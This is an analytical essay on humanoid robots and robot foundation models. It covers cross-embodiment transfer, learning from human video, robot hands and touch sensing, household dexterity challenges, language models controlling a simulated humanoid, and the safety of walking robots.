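Two models could both fold 80% of shirts on a new arm even though one needed a day of preparation and the other three months of engineering. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, argue that the research literature mostly hides this difference. Their survey, published in August, defines the embodiment gap as the gap between what robots can share and what a particular robot needs before it can act. They divide the remaining work into four kinds:

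- **Connecting plans to skills.** A model may correctly decide to open a drawer, but the robot needs a drawer-opening skill that the model can call on.
- **Aligning the controls.** The same command to move the hand 5 centimetres can produce different physical behaviour on two robots.
- **Managing contact and force.** "Lift the cup" remains the same goal when the robot has a different number of fingers, but it may need a different grasp.
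- **Safety and recovery.** The robot has to stop safely when something goes wrong, then try again or recover.

Three of the researchers independently classified 21 systems or groups of methods by what they share between robots and where most of the work remains. They placed none in the safety and recovery category. Domae and colleagues conclude that stopping safely and recovering after a failure is not yet a central goal of research on robot foundation models. That matters commercially because a factory robot has to run for whole shifts, while a robot in an experiment usually gets a fresh start after each attempt.

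All three researchers agreed about the remaining work for only 10 of the 21, compared with 16 when they judged what the robots shared. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as aligning the controls and managing contact. Still, if specialists who read the papers closely often disagree about what is left to do, an investor watching a demonstration has little chance of judging it. The survey proposes that researchers report the adaptation work and the causes of failure along with the success rate.

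Conventional automation also requires this work. Domae and colleagues note that system integrators, the firms that install industrial robots, do much of it using experience they rarely write down. The work is partly why installing a robot costs so much. A general model would have to reduce the integrator's bill as well as the number of demonstrations.

More data might do that, but Domae and colleagues say researchers can't yet tell which parts of the gap will shrink with larger models and which will still need engineering work. They cite Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, who thinks useful data will accumulate only once engineers have made robots reliable enough to work. They also say in the survey that deploying many robots with the same body makes it easier to train a large model for that body, which favours humanoid makers.

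### Wheeled humanoids as a compromise

A wheeled humanoid keeps the human layout except for the legs, which sceptics object to most. It also resembles robots that general models already control. Physical Intelligence's mobile robots, for example, have two arms on a wheeled base, and would look much like wheeled humanoids if they had a head and a pair of hands.

The London company Humanoid has developed its HMND 01 robot first on wheels and then on legs. A company that makes both can sell wheeled robots to sites with flat floors while legs improve, and may be able to reuse much of what those robots learn about handling objects on the legged ones. Some of it would need adjusting, because a legged robot has to shift its weight whenever it reaches or lifts, and an arm movement that is safe on a heavy wheeled base could tip it over.

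Wheeled humanoids are a sensible compromise if handling skills transfer between similar upper bodies but not between very different machines. A cautious reading of the evidence so far supports this, and it doesn't require a model that can control any robot. Wheeled humanoids could still lose to simpler robots, because a job at a fixed station may need only one arm, as Rethink's customers found with Baxter. They also can't serve sites with stairs, where a legged robot would face the least competition.

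### What it would mean for investors

If skills transfer easily between robot bodies, a humanoid maker loses much of its protection from competitors. Any firm could design a simpler body, license a model and compete for the easiest jobs. Humanoids would still sell where their shape is useful, but their makers would compete mostly on hardware, while the model maker collected a fee from every kind of robot.

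If skills don't transfer between bodies, each new body needs its own data, skills and testing. A standard body then gains value with every robot sold, because the next customer benefits from what the fleet has already learned. This is the outcome Figure needs, and it would favour the company with the largest fleet of identical robots, even if its design isn't the best.

The choice between a standard body and a simpler one depends on how many robots will share the cost of the new design. Suppose the standard humanoid costs *c* to build and a simpler robot costs *s*. Designing the simpler robot and adapting the model to it costs *B*, and *M* customers' robots will use the design. The simpler robot is worth developing when

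$$B < M(c - s)$$

If the humanoid cost $100,000 and the simpler robot $60,000, it would be worth spending up to $20 million on the new design for a market of 500 robots, but only $2 million for a market of 50. Better cross-embodiment learning lowers *B*, which makes a separate design worthwhile in smaller markets. Cheaper humanoids have the opposite effect because they reduce the saving on each robot. If mass production brought the humanoid down to $70,000, the limit for 500 robots would fall to $5 million.

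Even if models transfer easily to new bodies, their makers might not earn large profits either. Several companies are building similar models, and some release them for free. Physical Intelligence released the parameters and code of its first general model, π0, in February 2025. If good models become widely available, much of the benefit could go to customers, or to companies with data that others can't easily collect. A humanoid maker with a strong model could also license it for other bodies.

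For now, skills seem to transfer fairly well between arms with similar grippers but badly to unfamiliar hands, so a common standard would be most valuable for the hand. A company whose hand became that standard could sell it for fixed arms and wheeled robots as well as humanoids, and its investors wouldn't be relying on legged robots to succeed.

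## Whether a human-shaped robot learns more from human data

People have recorded far more video of human hands at work than of robot hands. If those recordings mainly help robots built like people, humanoid makers have training data that their competitors can't use as well. Figure's Project Go-Big is based on the idea that a robot with a body like ours should be able to learn directly from video of people.

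Human data is a reason to invest in humanoids only if human video helps robots learn and helps human-shaped robots more. Data that helped every robot equally would be no reason to build a humanoid. The evidence that human video helps has become strong over the past year, but much of it comes from robots with simple grippers, which makes the claim about human shape harder to defend.

### Turning video into robot movements

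A video of someone making coffee contains no motor commands, so developers use software to estimate how the person's hands moved. They mostly work from egocentric video, in which a camera on the person's head films roughly what they see. The software estimates the position of the wrists and finger joints in each frame, and tracks the camera's movement so that it can separate the movement of the hands from the movement of the head.

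The developers also have to decide how much of the hand to keep. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, reduce each hand to eight numbers: three for the position of the wrist, four for its orientation and one for how far open a gripper would be. They calculate the last number, *g*, from the distance *d* between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

$$g = \frac{d - d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{closed}}}$$

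They limit the result to between 0 and 1. If someone's fingertips are 1 centimetre apart when closed and 11 when open, a gap of 6 centimetres corresponds to a half-open gripper. The data leaves out the other three fingers.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps much more, retargeting 21 points on each human hand to the 22 joints of a five-fingered robot hand made by Sharpa. Developers can therefore prepare the same video for a gripper or a hand.

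Video of people is much more useful for training robots once software has estimated how their hands moved. In one experiment, *Open-HumanWAM* trained models on the same 1,000 hours of video, then trained each further on the same robot demonstrations. A model that had learned only to predict how the video would continue succeeded in 13.0% of attempts in simulated scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds. A model that had also learned the hand movements in about half of the video succeeded in 34.8%.

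### Evidence that human video helps robots

*EgoScale*, published in February 2026 by researchers at Nvidia and two American universities, used 20,854 hours of human video to train a robot model, more than 20 times as much as earlier studies of this kind. The footage came from homes, shops, repair businesses, building sites and many other settings. The robot was a wheeled humanoid with Sharpa hands, and its base and torso stayed still during the tests. It had to roll up a T-shirt, sort cards, move fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps and transfer liquid with a syringe. For most of these tasks, the model also learned from 100 teleoperated demonstrations.

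Zheng and colleagues repeated the training with different amounts of human video. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. This measure gives credit for partial progress, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts. A robot that grasped a bottle and turned the cap three times, but never got it off, would score 0.6.

In a harder test, the robot had to learn a new task from a single robot demonstration. For this, the model needed both the large video collection and a small dataset of people and robots doing similar things in matching scenes. The small dataset contained about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, covering 344 tabletop tasks. The people wore the same kinds of camera and motion tracker that the team used with the robot. After training on both collections, the model learned to fold a shirt with 88%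 success and unscrew water bottles with 55%. It had one robot demonstration for the shirt and one for each bottle, along with 100 matching human demonstrations of each. Models that lacked either collection failed.

Four hours of robot data is very little, but it has to come from the same type of robot that will use it, so a company that redesigns its robot's hand would probably need to record some of it again.

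In *HumanScale* (June 2026), Ma, Bi and colleagues pretrained the same model on either 5,000 hours of human video or 5,000 hours of recordings from various robots. They then post-trained both versions on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. They compared the two by validation loss, which is the model's error in predicting movements from robot recordings it hasn't trained on.

| Pretraining data | Loss on the 15 post-training tasks | Loss on 25 other tasks |
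|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Compared with pretraining on robot data, pretraining on human video lowered the loss by about 20% on the 25 unseen tasks and about 6% on the familiar tasks. The paper's abstract gives a larger reduction, 24%, which the body of the paper shows is relative to a model with neither kind of pretraining. The abstract's phrase "with the same amount of pretraining data" makes the 24% read like a comparison with robot data.

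The largest gains in the abstract also come from comparison with a model that had no pretraining. On a physical robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 40% and 0% for the model without that pretraining. *HumanScale* does not report a physical test of the model pretrained on robot data, so we don't know how much of this advantage that model would have shared.

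Comparing the two sources by the hour also favours human video. In the 100-hour versions of the datasets, the human video contained about 45,000 separate movements and the robot data only about 8,000, because teleoperated robots move slowly and often sit idle. This is an advantage for a company that pays by the hour, but it means the experiment doesn't show that one human example is as good as one robot example. The team also kept the robot pretraining tasks separate from the test tasks but describes no such precaution for the human video, so some of the people filmed may have been doing jobs very like those in the test.

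*Open-HumanWAM*, which followed in November 2026, measured completed tasks instead of prediction error, using a simulator with 50 two-armed tabletop tasks. It shares several leading authors with *HumanScale*, so it isn't an independent replication. In scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, the model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video succeeded in 52.3% of attempts, compared with 45.6% for the model pretrained on the same amount of robot data. Even 1,000 hours of human video beat 5,000 hours of robot data. With only 100 hours of each, robot data was slightly better in unfamiliar scenes.

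The team then increased the human video to 50,000 hours. The success rate stayed between 87% and 89% in scenes like those in the demonstrations. In scenes with new backgrounds, it rose from 49.1% with 100 hours of video to 73.2% with 50,000. Human video apparently did more to help the robot cope with new surroundings than to improve its basic skill. Tests on a physical robot gave a similar result. When the researchers changed the tablecloth or the lighting, a model trained without human video succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts, and a model trained with it succeeded in 27.

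The *Open-HumanWAM* paper also cites Dyna-2, a project that used a million hours of human video. Dyna-2 reported that a model's predictions of robot movements kept improving with more video, and that its performance on real tasks after post-training also improved.

*SHAPE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Sharpa, provides better independent support. The researchers kept the model, the robot data and the amount of training the same, and added 2,811 hours of human video. The average score on six tasks with a two-handed robot rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Sharpa sells the hands, so it has an interest in the result, but the comparison is fair.

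All of these projects used robot data. Even *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the latest models, published on 1 December, combined 7,831 hours of human video with 346 hours of robot recordings. This fits Levine's view that substitutes can supplement real robot experience but not replace it.

### What ten times more video would achieve

In both *EgoScale* and *HumanScale*, the loss fell by roughly the same amount each time the quantity of human video doubled. The formula for this pattern is

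$$L = a - b \ln D$$

where *L* is the loss, *D* is the number of hours of video, and *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers fit to their results. Each doubling lowers the loss by *b* ln 2, whether it adds 100 hours or 100,000. Improvement therefore continues, but each further step costs twice as much video as the last.

On *HumanScale*'s unseen tasks, the loss fell from 0.0234 with 100 hours to 0.0204 with 5,000. A line through those two points gives

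$$b = \frac{0.0234 - 0.0204}{\ln(5000/100)} = \frac{0.0030}{3.91} \approx 0.00077$$

Ten times more video would lower the loss by *b* ln 10, or about 0.0018, which is about 9% of the loss at 5,000 hours. The table extends the line further, assuming the trend holds.

| Hours of human video | Predicted loss | Reduction from 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0204 | – |
| 50,000 | 0.0186 | 9% |
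| 500,000 | 0.0169 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0163 | 20% |

At this rate, halving the loss would take about 3 billion hours of video, so most of an improvement that large would have to come from better models or better hand tracking.

The formula printed in *EgoScale* is L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D, with *D* in hours. This can't be right, because the loss is an average of squared errors, which can't be negative, and the formula gives a negative loss above about 3,000 hours. The numbers make sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The loss then falls from 0.024 with 1,000 hours to about 0.015 with 20,000, a drop of more than a third. This trend can't be compared with the apparently much shallower one in *HumanScale*, because *EgoScale* tested how well its model predicted human movements, while *HumanScale* tested predictions of robot movements.

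A 9% reduction could still be worthwhile if video is cheap enough to collect. *HumanScale* lists a 2,976-hour robot dataset that took a fleet of 100 robots to produce, and more than 100,000 hours of head-camera video from factory workers.

Variety matters as well as quantity. In *Open-HumanWAM*, the success rate improved more slowly when hours of video increased without new tasks or places. In scenes with new backgrounds, each tenfold increase in video raised the success rate by almost five percentage points more when variety grew too. A company that films thousands of similar shifts in one warehouse may get less from them than the formula suggests.

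### Lower loss and reliable work

A model can get better at predicting recorded movements and still be unreliable at performing tasks. The loss averages prediction error over the whole recording, but a task often depends on a few moments of contact, such as when a plug meets its socket. A small error at one of those moments can ruin an otherwise nearly perfect attempt.

The recordings also show what to do next when everything so far has gone to plan, but a working robot has to continue from its own mistakes, which can put it in situations its training data doesn't cover. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step job without error only 82% of the time.

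Zheng and colleagues found that the loss closely tracked task completion, but they tested only versions of one model on a few laboratory tasks. The loss helps developers decide which version is better, but gives little indication of whether any of them is good enough for a customer.

The *SHAPE* model had the best average score of the three compared, but it pushed a connector back into its socket in only 2 of 20 attempts for each of two connector types. The *Open-HumanWAM* model pretrained on 50,000 hours completed 92% of attempts on one simulated benchmark and 14% on another that also tests memory, precision and long sequences of actions.

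Even at the 90% success rate in *HumanScale*, a robot that handled one item a minute would fail six times an hour, and someone would have to correct each failure.

### Robots with grippers learn from people too

Physical Intelligence has tested human video on robots that don't look like people. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used ARX robots, which have two arms, each with a simple gripper. The model controlled each gripper with one number for how far to open it.

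The researchers collected 14 hours of human video for four tasks. They treated a person as one more kind of robot, using the positions of the palm and two fingers in place of the gripper's position. They didn't try to infer from the video when a gripper should open or close, so the model had to learn that from robot data alone.

Each task included something that appeared only in the human video. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed someone sorting them by colour.

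| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying spices in an unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing unfamiliar objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The figures for spices and the dresser are success rates. The other two are the shares of objects or eggs the robot put in the right place.

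Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models pretrained on more or less varied robot data. Human video didn't help when pretraining included none or a quarter of the full variety. It clearly helped when pretraining included three-quarters or all of it, and helped even more when the researchers added data from other kinds of robot. For the dresser, human video may even have worsened the performance of models with less varied pretraining.

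Their explanation is that a model with enough varied experience learns to represent a task separately from the body doing it. When they plotted the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings, the two formed separate groups after little pretraining but overlapped after a lot. If they are right, the companies best able to use human video will be those with the most varied robot data. That would favour a model maker with many kinds of robot, such as Physical Intelligence itself, over a humanoid maker with only one kind.

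On the study's table-clearing task, human video improved the ARX robot's performance about as much as recordings from a different robot, a UR5 arm. Neither helped as much as data from the ARX itself. On the egg and dresser tasks, human data was nearly as good as data from the target robot.

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), the company's own summary of the work, acknowledges that some methods use humanoid hardware to match human motion more closely. It says these methods can be effective but tend to lose generality as they improve transfer.

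*HumanScale* also used a gripper format, describing each human hand by its position and how far open an equivalent gripper would be. It then tested the model on a two-armed robot. So the best-known evidence that human video can beat robot data comes from a system that ignores most of what human fingers do.

Another approach is to have people do ordinary tasks with hand-held devices that resemble a robot's gripper and track their own movement. Xiaomi pretrained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on a large collection of these recordings. They capture human skill in a variety of places, and they already fit a robot with a gripper. People work less naturally with such a device than with their own hands, and someone has to distribute the devices, so this data will probably never be as plentiful as video. But it gives makers of simpler robots a way to use human data without copying the human hand.

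### What a human-like hand adds

Some human skills don't transfer directly to a gripper. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes objects that a person could wrap a hand around but that were too wide for a gripper, although one that opened wider could grasp them. In *ART* (2026), a system that applied knowledge of human grasps directly to a parallel-jaw gripper succeeded in 58.3% of 480 physical trials. A version that learned to adapt this knowledge to the gripper reached 86.5%. Software could therefore correct much of the mismatch, at least for grasping.

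Tasks that depend on separate fingers are different. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained their model on wrist movements alone, it did badly on every task, especially those with tongs and cards, where the robot held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. The finger movements in the video were clearly valuable, and a robot needs fingers to make full use of them. This is the best evidence in these studies for the humanoid makers' claim, although it supports human-like hands rather than a human-like body.

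A robot can learn from human data without having a close copy of the human hand. Zheng and colleagues tried their pretrained model on a Unitree G1 whose three-fingered hands have seven joints each, although they had prepared the human video for a hand with 22. Human pretraining raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks, putting a pen in a bin and dishes in a rack, but the model also needed some recordings from the G1. The experiment is good evidence that skills can transfer between very different hands. Because the G1 is a humanoid, it doesn't test whether they transfer to other kinds of body.

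A close copy of the human body doesn't remove the need for robot data either. In a further experiment, the *SHAPE* team started with a model already trained on 228 hours of robot recordings from other tasks, then used only human demonstrations to teach it to pick up an aubergine, pick up a cup and stack cups. The robot's five-fingered hands also differed from a person's, so the team had to adapt the human movements to them. Video also can't record what the person felt by touch.

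Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared hands and grippers more directly in *H2R-Bench*, though only in generated video. They gave 11 video-generation models the same 120 clips of people at work and had each replace the person with a robot that had a gripper in one version and a multi-fingered hand in the other. AI judges scored most aspects of the results, and their rankings agreed well with those of human raters.

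The videos with hands scored 3.3 points higher on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, and were better for 9 of the 11 models. For the three best models, the advantage was about 7 points. The videos with hands were hardly any better at showing the task completed. Almost all the difference came from whether the robot touched the object in a suitable way and whether the video showed the kind of robot the researchers had asked for.

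The contact result supports the humanoid makers, and it held for all 11 models. The result for the kind of robot is less relevant, because it may only be easier for a video model to turn a human hand into a robot hand than into a gripper. No physical robot learned from these videos, so we can't infer from the 3-point advantage how much better a robot with hands would work.

Human data might also help with whole-body movements. For *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded 500 hours of people walking, bending, reaching and carrying things while wearing body trackers and a camera at about the height of the robot's. They adapted these movements to a legged Unitree G1 and then added robot demonstrations. The robot completed 62.5% of attempts at four tasks, such as carrying a box and putting a chair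 in place, compared with 40% for the best competing model.

In the study's two stages of training on human data, the whole-body recordings contributed more than the video of hands. A fixed arm could not use data about walking and bending, and a wheeled robot could use only some of it. But every robot in the physical comparison was a G1, so the study doesn't show whether a wheeled robot could have learned to move the same boxes with less data.

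These 500 hours required special equipment. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* that most human datasets contain staged movements that resemble what a robot would do. They recorded 28 hours of natural movement with accurate hand tracking and found that differences between human and robot motion could still hinder learning. People move quickly, use both hands at once and change grip without thinking. A more human-like robot might follow such movements better, which would make ordinary video more useful for training it, but this is still untested.

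### The experiment that would settle it

To find out whether human shape helps, researchers would need to compare how much two robots gain from the same human data. It isn't enough to show that a robot with hands performs better, because it might have done so without any human video. If *S* is the success rate, the extra benefit from the hand is

$$\left(S_{\text{hand}}^{\text{with}} - S_{\text{hand}}^{\text{without}}\right) - \left(S_{\text{gripper}}^{\text{with}} - S_{\text{gripper}}^{\text{without}}\right)$$

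where "with" and "without" refer to human video. A positive result would support the humanoid makers.

*ImMimic* (2025) includes a small version of this comparison on a pick-and-place task. Adding 50 human videos raised the success rate of a Robotiq gripper from 0.4 to 1.0, and that of a five-fingered Ability hand from 0.8 to 0.9. The gripper therefore gained 0.5 more than the hand. But the hand had little room to improve, and both robots reached 1.0 with 100 videos, so the task was too easy for us to learn much from the difference.

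A better experiment would give each robot the same arms, cameras, human video, model and amount of training, and an equal number of demonstrations recorded on that robot. The researchers would change only the hand, from a gripper to three fingers to five. They would choose tasks that are difficult for every version, and report one set of results for tasks that require separate fingers and another for tasks that don't. To test the rest of the body, they could put the same arms and hands on a fixed stand, a wheeled base and a pair of legs.

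They should also vary the training data. If human shape matters in the way Project Go-Big assumes, the hand's advantage should grow with the amount of human video. If Physical Intelligence's explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as the model learns from more kinds of robots.

A project called Liber-0 seems to have come closest to testing whether a human-shaped robot learns more from human data. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field, the project found that a more human-like robot benefited more from the same human data. It also found that 10,000 hours of recordings from people wearing gloves were more useful than 2 million hours of web video. The first result is what humanoid makers have been hoping for. The second suggests that they will have to pay for much of their data, since existing web video is a poor replacement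 for careful recordings. Neither result shows how much a complete humanoid, with legs, would gain over a simpler robot with a pair of good hands.

The size of any advantage from human data also matters. In the earlier example, making a robot much cheaper to adapt to each task only slightly reduced the number of tasks it needed to break even, so if human data only makes training cheaper, it won't do much to justify a more expensive body. It would be worth far more if it let humanoids learn skilled finger work that simpler robots can't do at all, provided their hands are good enough.

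## Whether current hands and legs are capable and safe enough

Skills learned from people are useful only to a robot whose hands can perform them. Brooks doubts that robots will manage much skilled handwork soon, mainly because they have little sense of touch. He also thinks full-size walking robots are too dangerous to stand near, which would keep them out of many of the workplaces they are supposed to fit.

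### The argument from touch

Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden made two videos of the same woman lighting a match. In the first, she takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she takes four times as long. She can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles, but she repeatedly fails to pick one up, then fumbles as she turns it the right way round.

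Brooks uses the videos because millions of factory workers do tasks of about this difficulty all day. He cites a count of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also signal stretch and force.

Nobody has an established way to record and replay all this, and Brooks thinks learning works only where people can already capture the right signal. He concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity won't be used profitably for more than ten years, until after 2035.

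He adds that developers may be teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical controller maps what the robot senses now to what it should do now. People often seem to follow a plan, such as finding the match, gripping it, turning it and striking it, and they use touch to adjust each step. A robot might have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

One of Brooks's readers pointed out a weakness in the match test as evidence about robots. The woman had relied on touch all her life and lost it suddenly, whereas a robot could learn from the start to rely on other signals. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires. Without touch, he said, nobody can find the right object in the inside pocket of a bag without looking. That is a good reply for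 work the robot can't see, but it doesn't cover the many factory tasks that are done in plain view.

Researchers have also begun to record touch. Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers, which have touch sensors. The recording pairs skilled human movements with readings from those sensors. Brooks considers this a step beyond video but a long way from capturing everything a person feels.

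### Fifteen household tasks

In September 2025, Holson, who works with Brooks at the robotics company Robust.AI, posted *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a test of what robots could do next. It has five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. Entrants had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working on its own. The robot could have wheels and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He chose tasks that he thought would need more force, touch or precision than robots then had, and guessed that hanging up a dress shirt was 3 to 10 years away.

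Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company completed most of the tasks by December.

| Event | Hardest task completed | Harder task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: going through a self-closing door with a lever handle | – |
| Laundry | Silver: turning a sock inside out | Hanging a dress shirt (the gripper was too wide for the sleeve) |
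| Tools | Gold: using a key | – |
| Fingertips | Silver: using a dog-waste bag | Peeling an orange without a tool |
| Wet work | Gold: washing a greasy pan | – |

The robots had simple grippers and either a fixed or a mobile base, and were not humanoids with human-like hands. The company adapted a model based on π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. A version of the model without the company's robot pretraining never succeeded and got 9% of the way through on average.

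Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with completing 11 of the 15 tasks, which seems to include peeling the orange, though the robot used a metal tool. Holson told the magazine he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing, but learned on a visit to the company that its robots had none. Instead, a wrist camera records the rubber fingertips bending and the bread sinking under the knife, and the model infers the force from those images.

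This result counts against Brooks, who had told a reader that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." But he was mainly criticizing the plan to teach robots dexterity from ordinary video of people, and Physical Intelligence trained its robots by teleoperation. Its success shows that sight can replace touch in many tasks, but it doesn't show whether human video can replace robot data.

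Holson's time limit is loose enough that the woman with numb fingertips, who took four times as long as usual, would have qualified for a medal with plenty of time to spare. That slowdown would still matter to a factory that pays for output per hour.

A robot with a 52% success rate would need about two attempts per success if it always noticed its failures and could start afresh. That might be acceptable when it is using a key, but not if a failed attempt tears a bag or breaks a plate. Holson also warned that the robots might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different, and that each step towards coping with such changes seems to take about ten times more data.

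In January 2026 he set harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several, such as catching an egg, hammering a nail and throwing a yo-yo, require speed, so extra time helps much less. He also pointed out that nobody had yet done the key task as he had set it, which was to use keys dropped into one hand without help from the other. Physical Intelligence's robot had picked them up from a table. Holson thinks robots have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". Understanding AI calls the December result a genuine accomplishment, but says robots remain far from human performance even on these fairly simple tasks and struggle with jobs that have many parts.

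Specialists disagree about how much further robots can go without sensing force. Parada told Quanta Magazine that Google DeepMind had been surprised by how much its models could do simply by moving between positions. Kuindersma accepts that some useful tasks don't need force control, but he sees "no world" in which useful autonomous humanoids rely on position alone. Parada agrees that more data of the current kind probably won't be enough, because most humanoids, unlike people, don't feel a bottle cap resist as they turn it.

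### Hands that can feel

Hardware for touch is improving and getting much cheaper. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, long a standard research model, costs more than $100,000, while a newer hand with 22 powered joints sells for about $6,500, according to Pei's survey of work up to early November 2026. Chinese market trackers expect shipments of robot hands to rise from about 19,000 in 2025 to 70,000 in 2026. MIDAS, an academic design, has 283 touch sensors that each measure force in three directions, and its parts cost less than $3,000. That is one sensor for every 60 receptors in Brooks's count, though a sensor and a receptor don't measure quite the same thing.

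Most early working humanoids have simpler hands, with about six motors that move the fingers through rigid links. Pei describes these hands as strong, durable and cheap, but poor at moving an object within the hand. More joints seem to help. The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 powered joints achieved stable grasps 15% to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. Xiaomi makes a 21-joint hand, so it has an interest in that finding.

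Durability may be a bigger obstacle than touch. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The open-source ORCA hand ran for 10,000 cycles without failing, which is about 28 hours of work at one grasp every ten seconds. The maker of the Wuji Hand claims more than 300,000 cycles, or about 830 hours at the same pace. Both figures are minimums, but a factory would want evidence covering years. Pei finds little evidence about long-term reliability.

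In *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware*, an August 2026 Agility Robotics article, Hurst expects future robot hands to use motors in the forearm to pull the fingers by tendons, much as forearm muscles move human fingers. Tendons wear out, so he would treat them as replaceable parts, like the soles of the robot's feet. He doesn't think the hands need to look human. He compares today's five-fingered hands to early flying machines with flapping wings, which copied birds because their designers didn't yet understand flight.

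Pei also finds little evidence that skills learned with one kind of touch sensor carry over to another. This gives Brooks's complaint some practical support. Unlike cameras, which produce similar pictures whoever makes them, touch sensors from different makers may produce signals with little in common, so each company may have to collect its own touch data.

### Language models at the controls

Since September 2026, some of the fastest progress in robot control has come from general-purpose language models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested how well such models could operate a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and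 layout.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Astra also had perfect scores at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model put any laundry in the washing machine, and in the models' 90 combined attempts at loading the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

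The short practice time is the most encouraging finding for anyone hoping to sell a general-purpose robot, because a machine that needs only five attempts to learn a new job would be cheap to adapt. But the failures were in two ordinary household jobs that involve a lot of contact. The test was also run in simulation, where hands don't wear out and nobody can be injured, so it is evidence about control, not hardware.

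Speed and cost are further problems. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra could control real robot arms directly but paused for seconds before each movement. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the top language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots. Each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, enough to pay a person $20 an hour for nearly six hours.

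Those costs may fall quickly. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system could do at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November, after rising by only eight percentage points in the previous year. Playground calculates that if the recent pace continued for another year, the top model would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter of them. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, but even the slower pace makes Brooks's ten-year forecast look too pessimistic about control. He could still be right about how long durable hands will take to build.

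### Why a walking robot falls

When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, brakes can hold its joints in place. A standing two-legged robot stays upright only by making constant small corrections. Cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, stops those corrections, and the robot could fall and injure someone.

The simplified physics behind the zero-moment point shows how little time there is. If the robot can no longer shift the pressure under its foot, its centre of mass accelerates away from the point of support:

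$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{h}\,x \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x(t) = x_0\cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

Here *x* is how far the centre of mass has moved sideways from the support, *x*₀ is its starting value and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. For a robot whose mass is centred 0.9 metres up, a lean of 1 centimetre grows to 10 centimetres in 0.9 seconds. This assumes the legs stay stiff. Without power, the knees may also fold, and the robot can collapse even faster.

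A powered robot can be dangerous too. When it starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to catch it. If the feet reach the ground, the legs push against it and get rid of that energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If they don't, Brooks warns, a metal leg may be moving fast through the air and could badly hurt anyone in its path. Human legs have springy tendons and need less effort to stay balanced.

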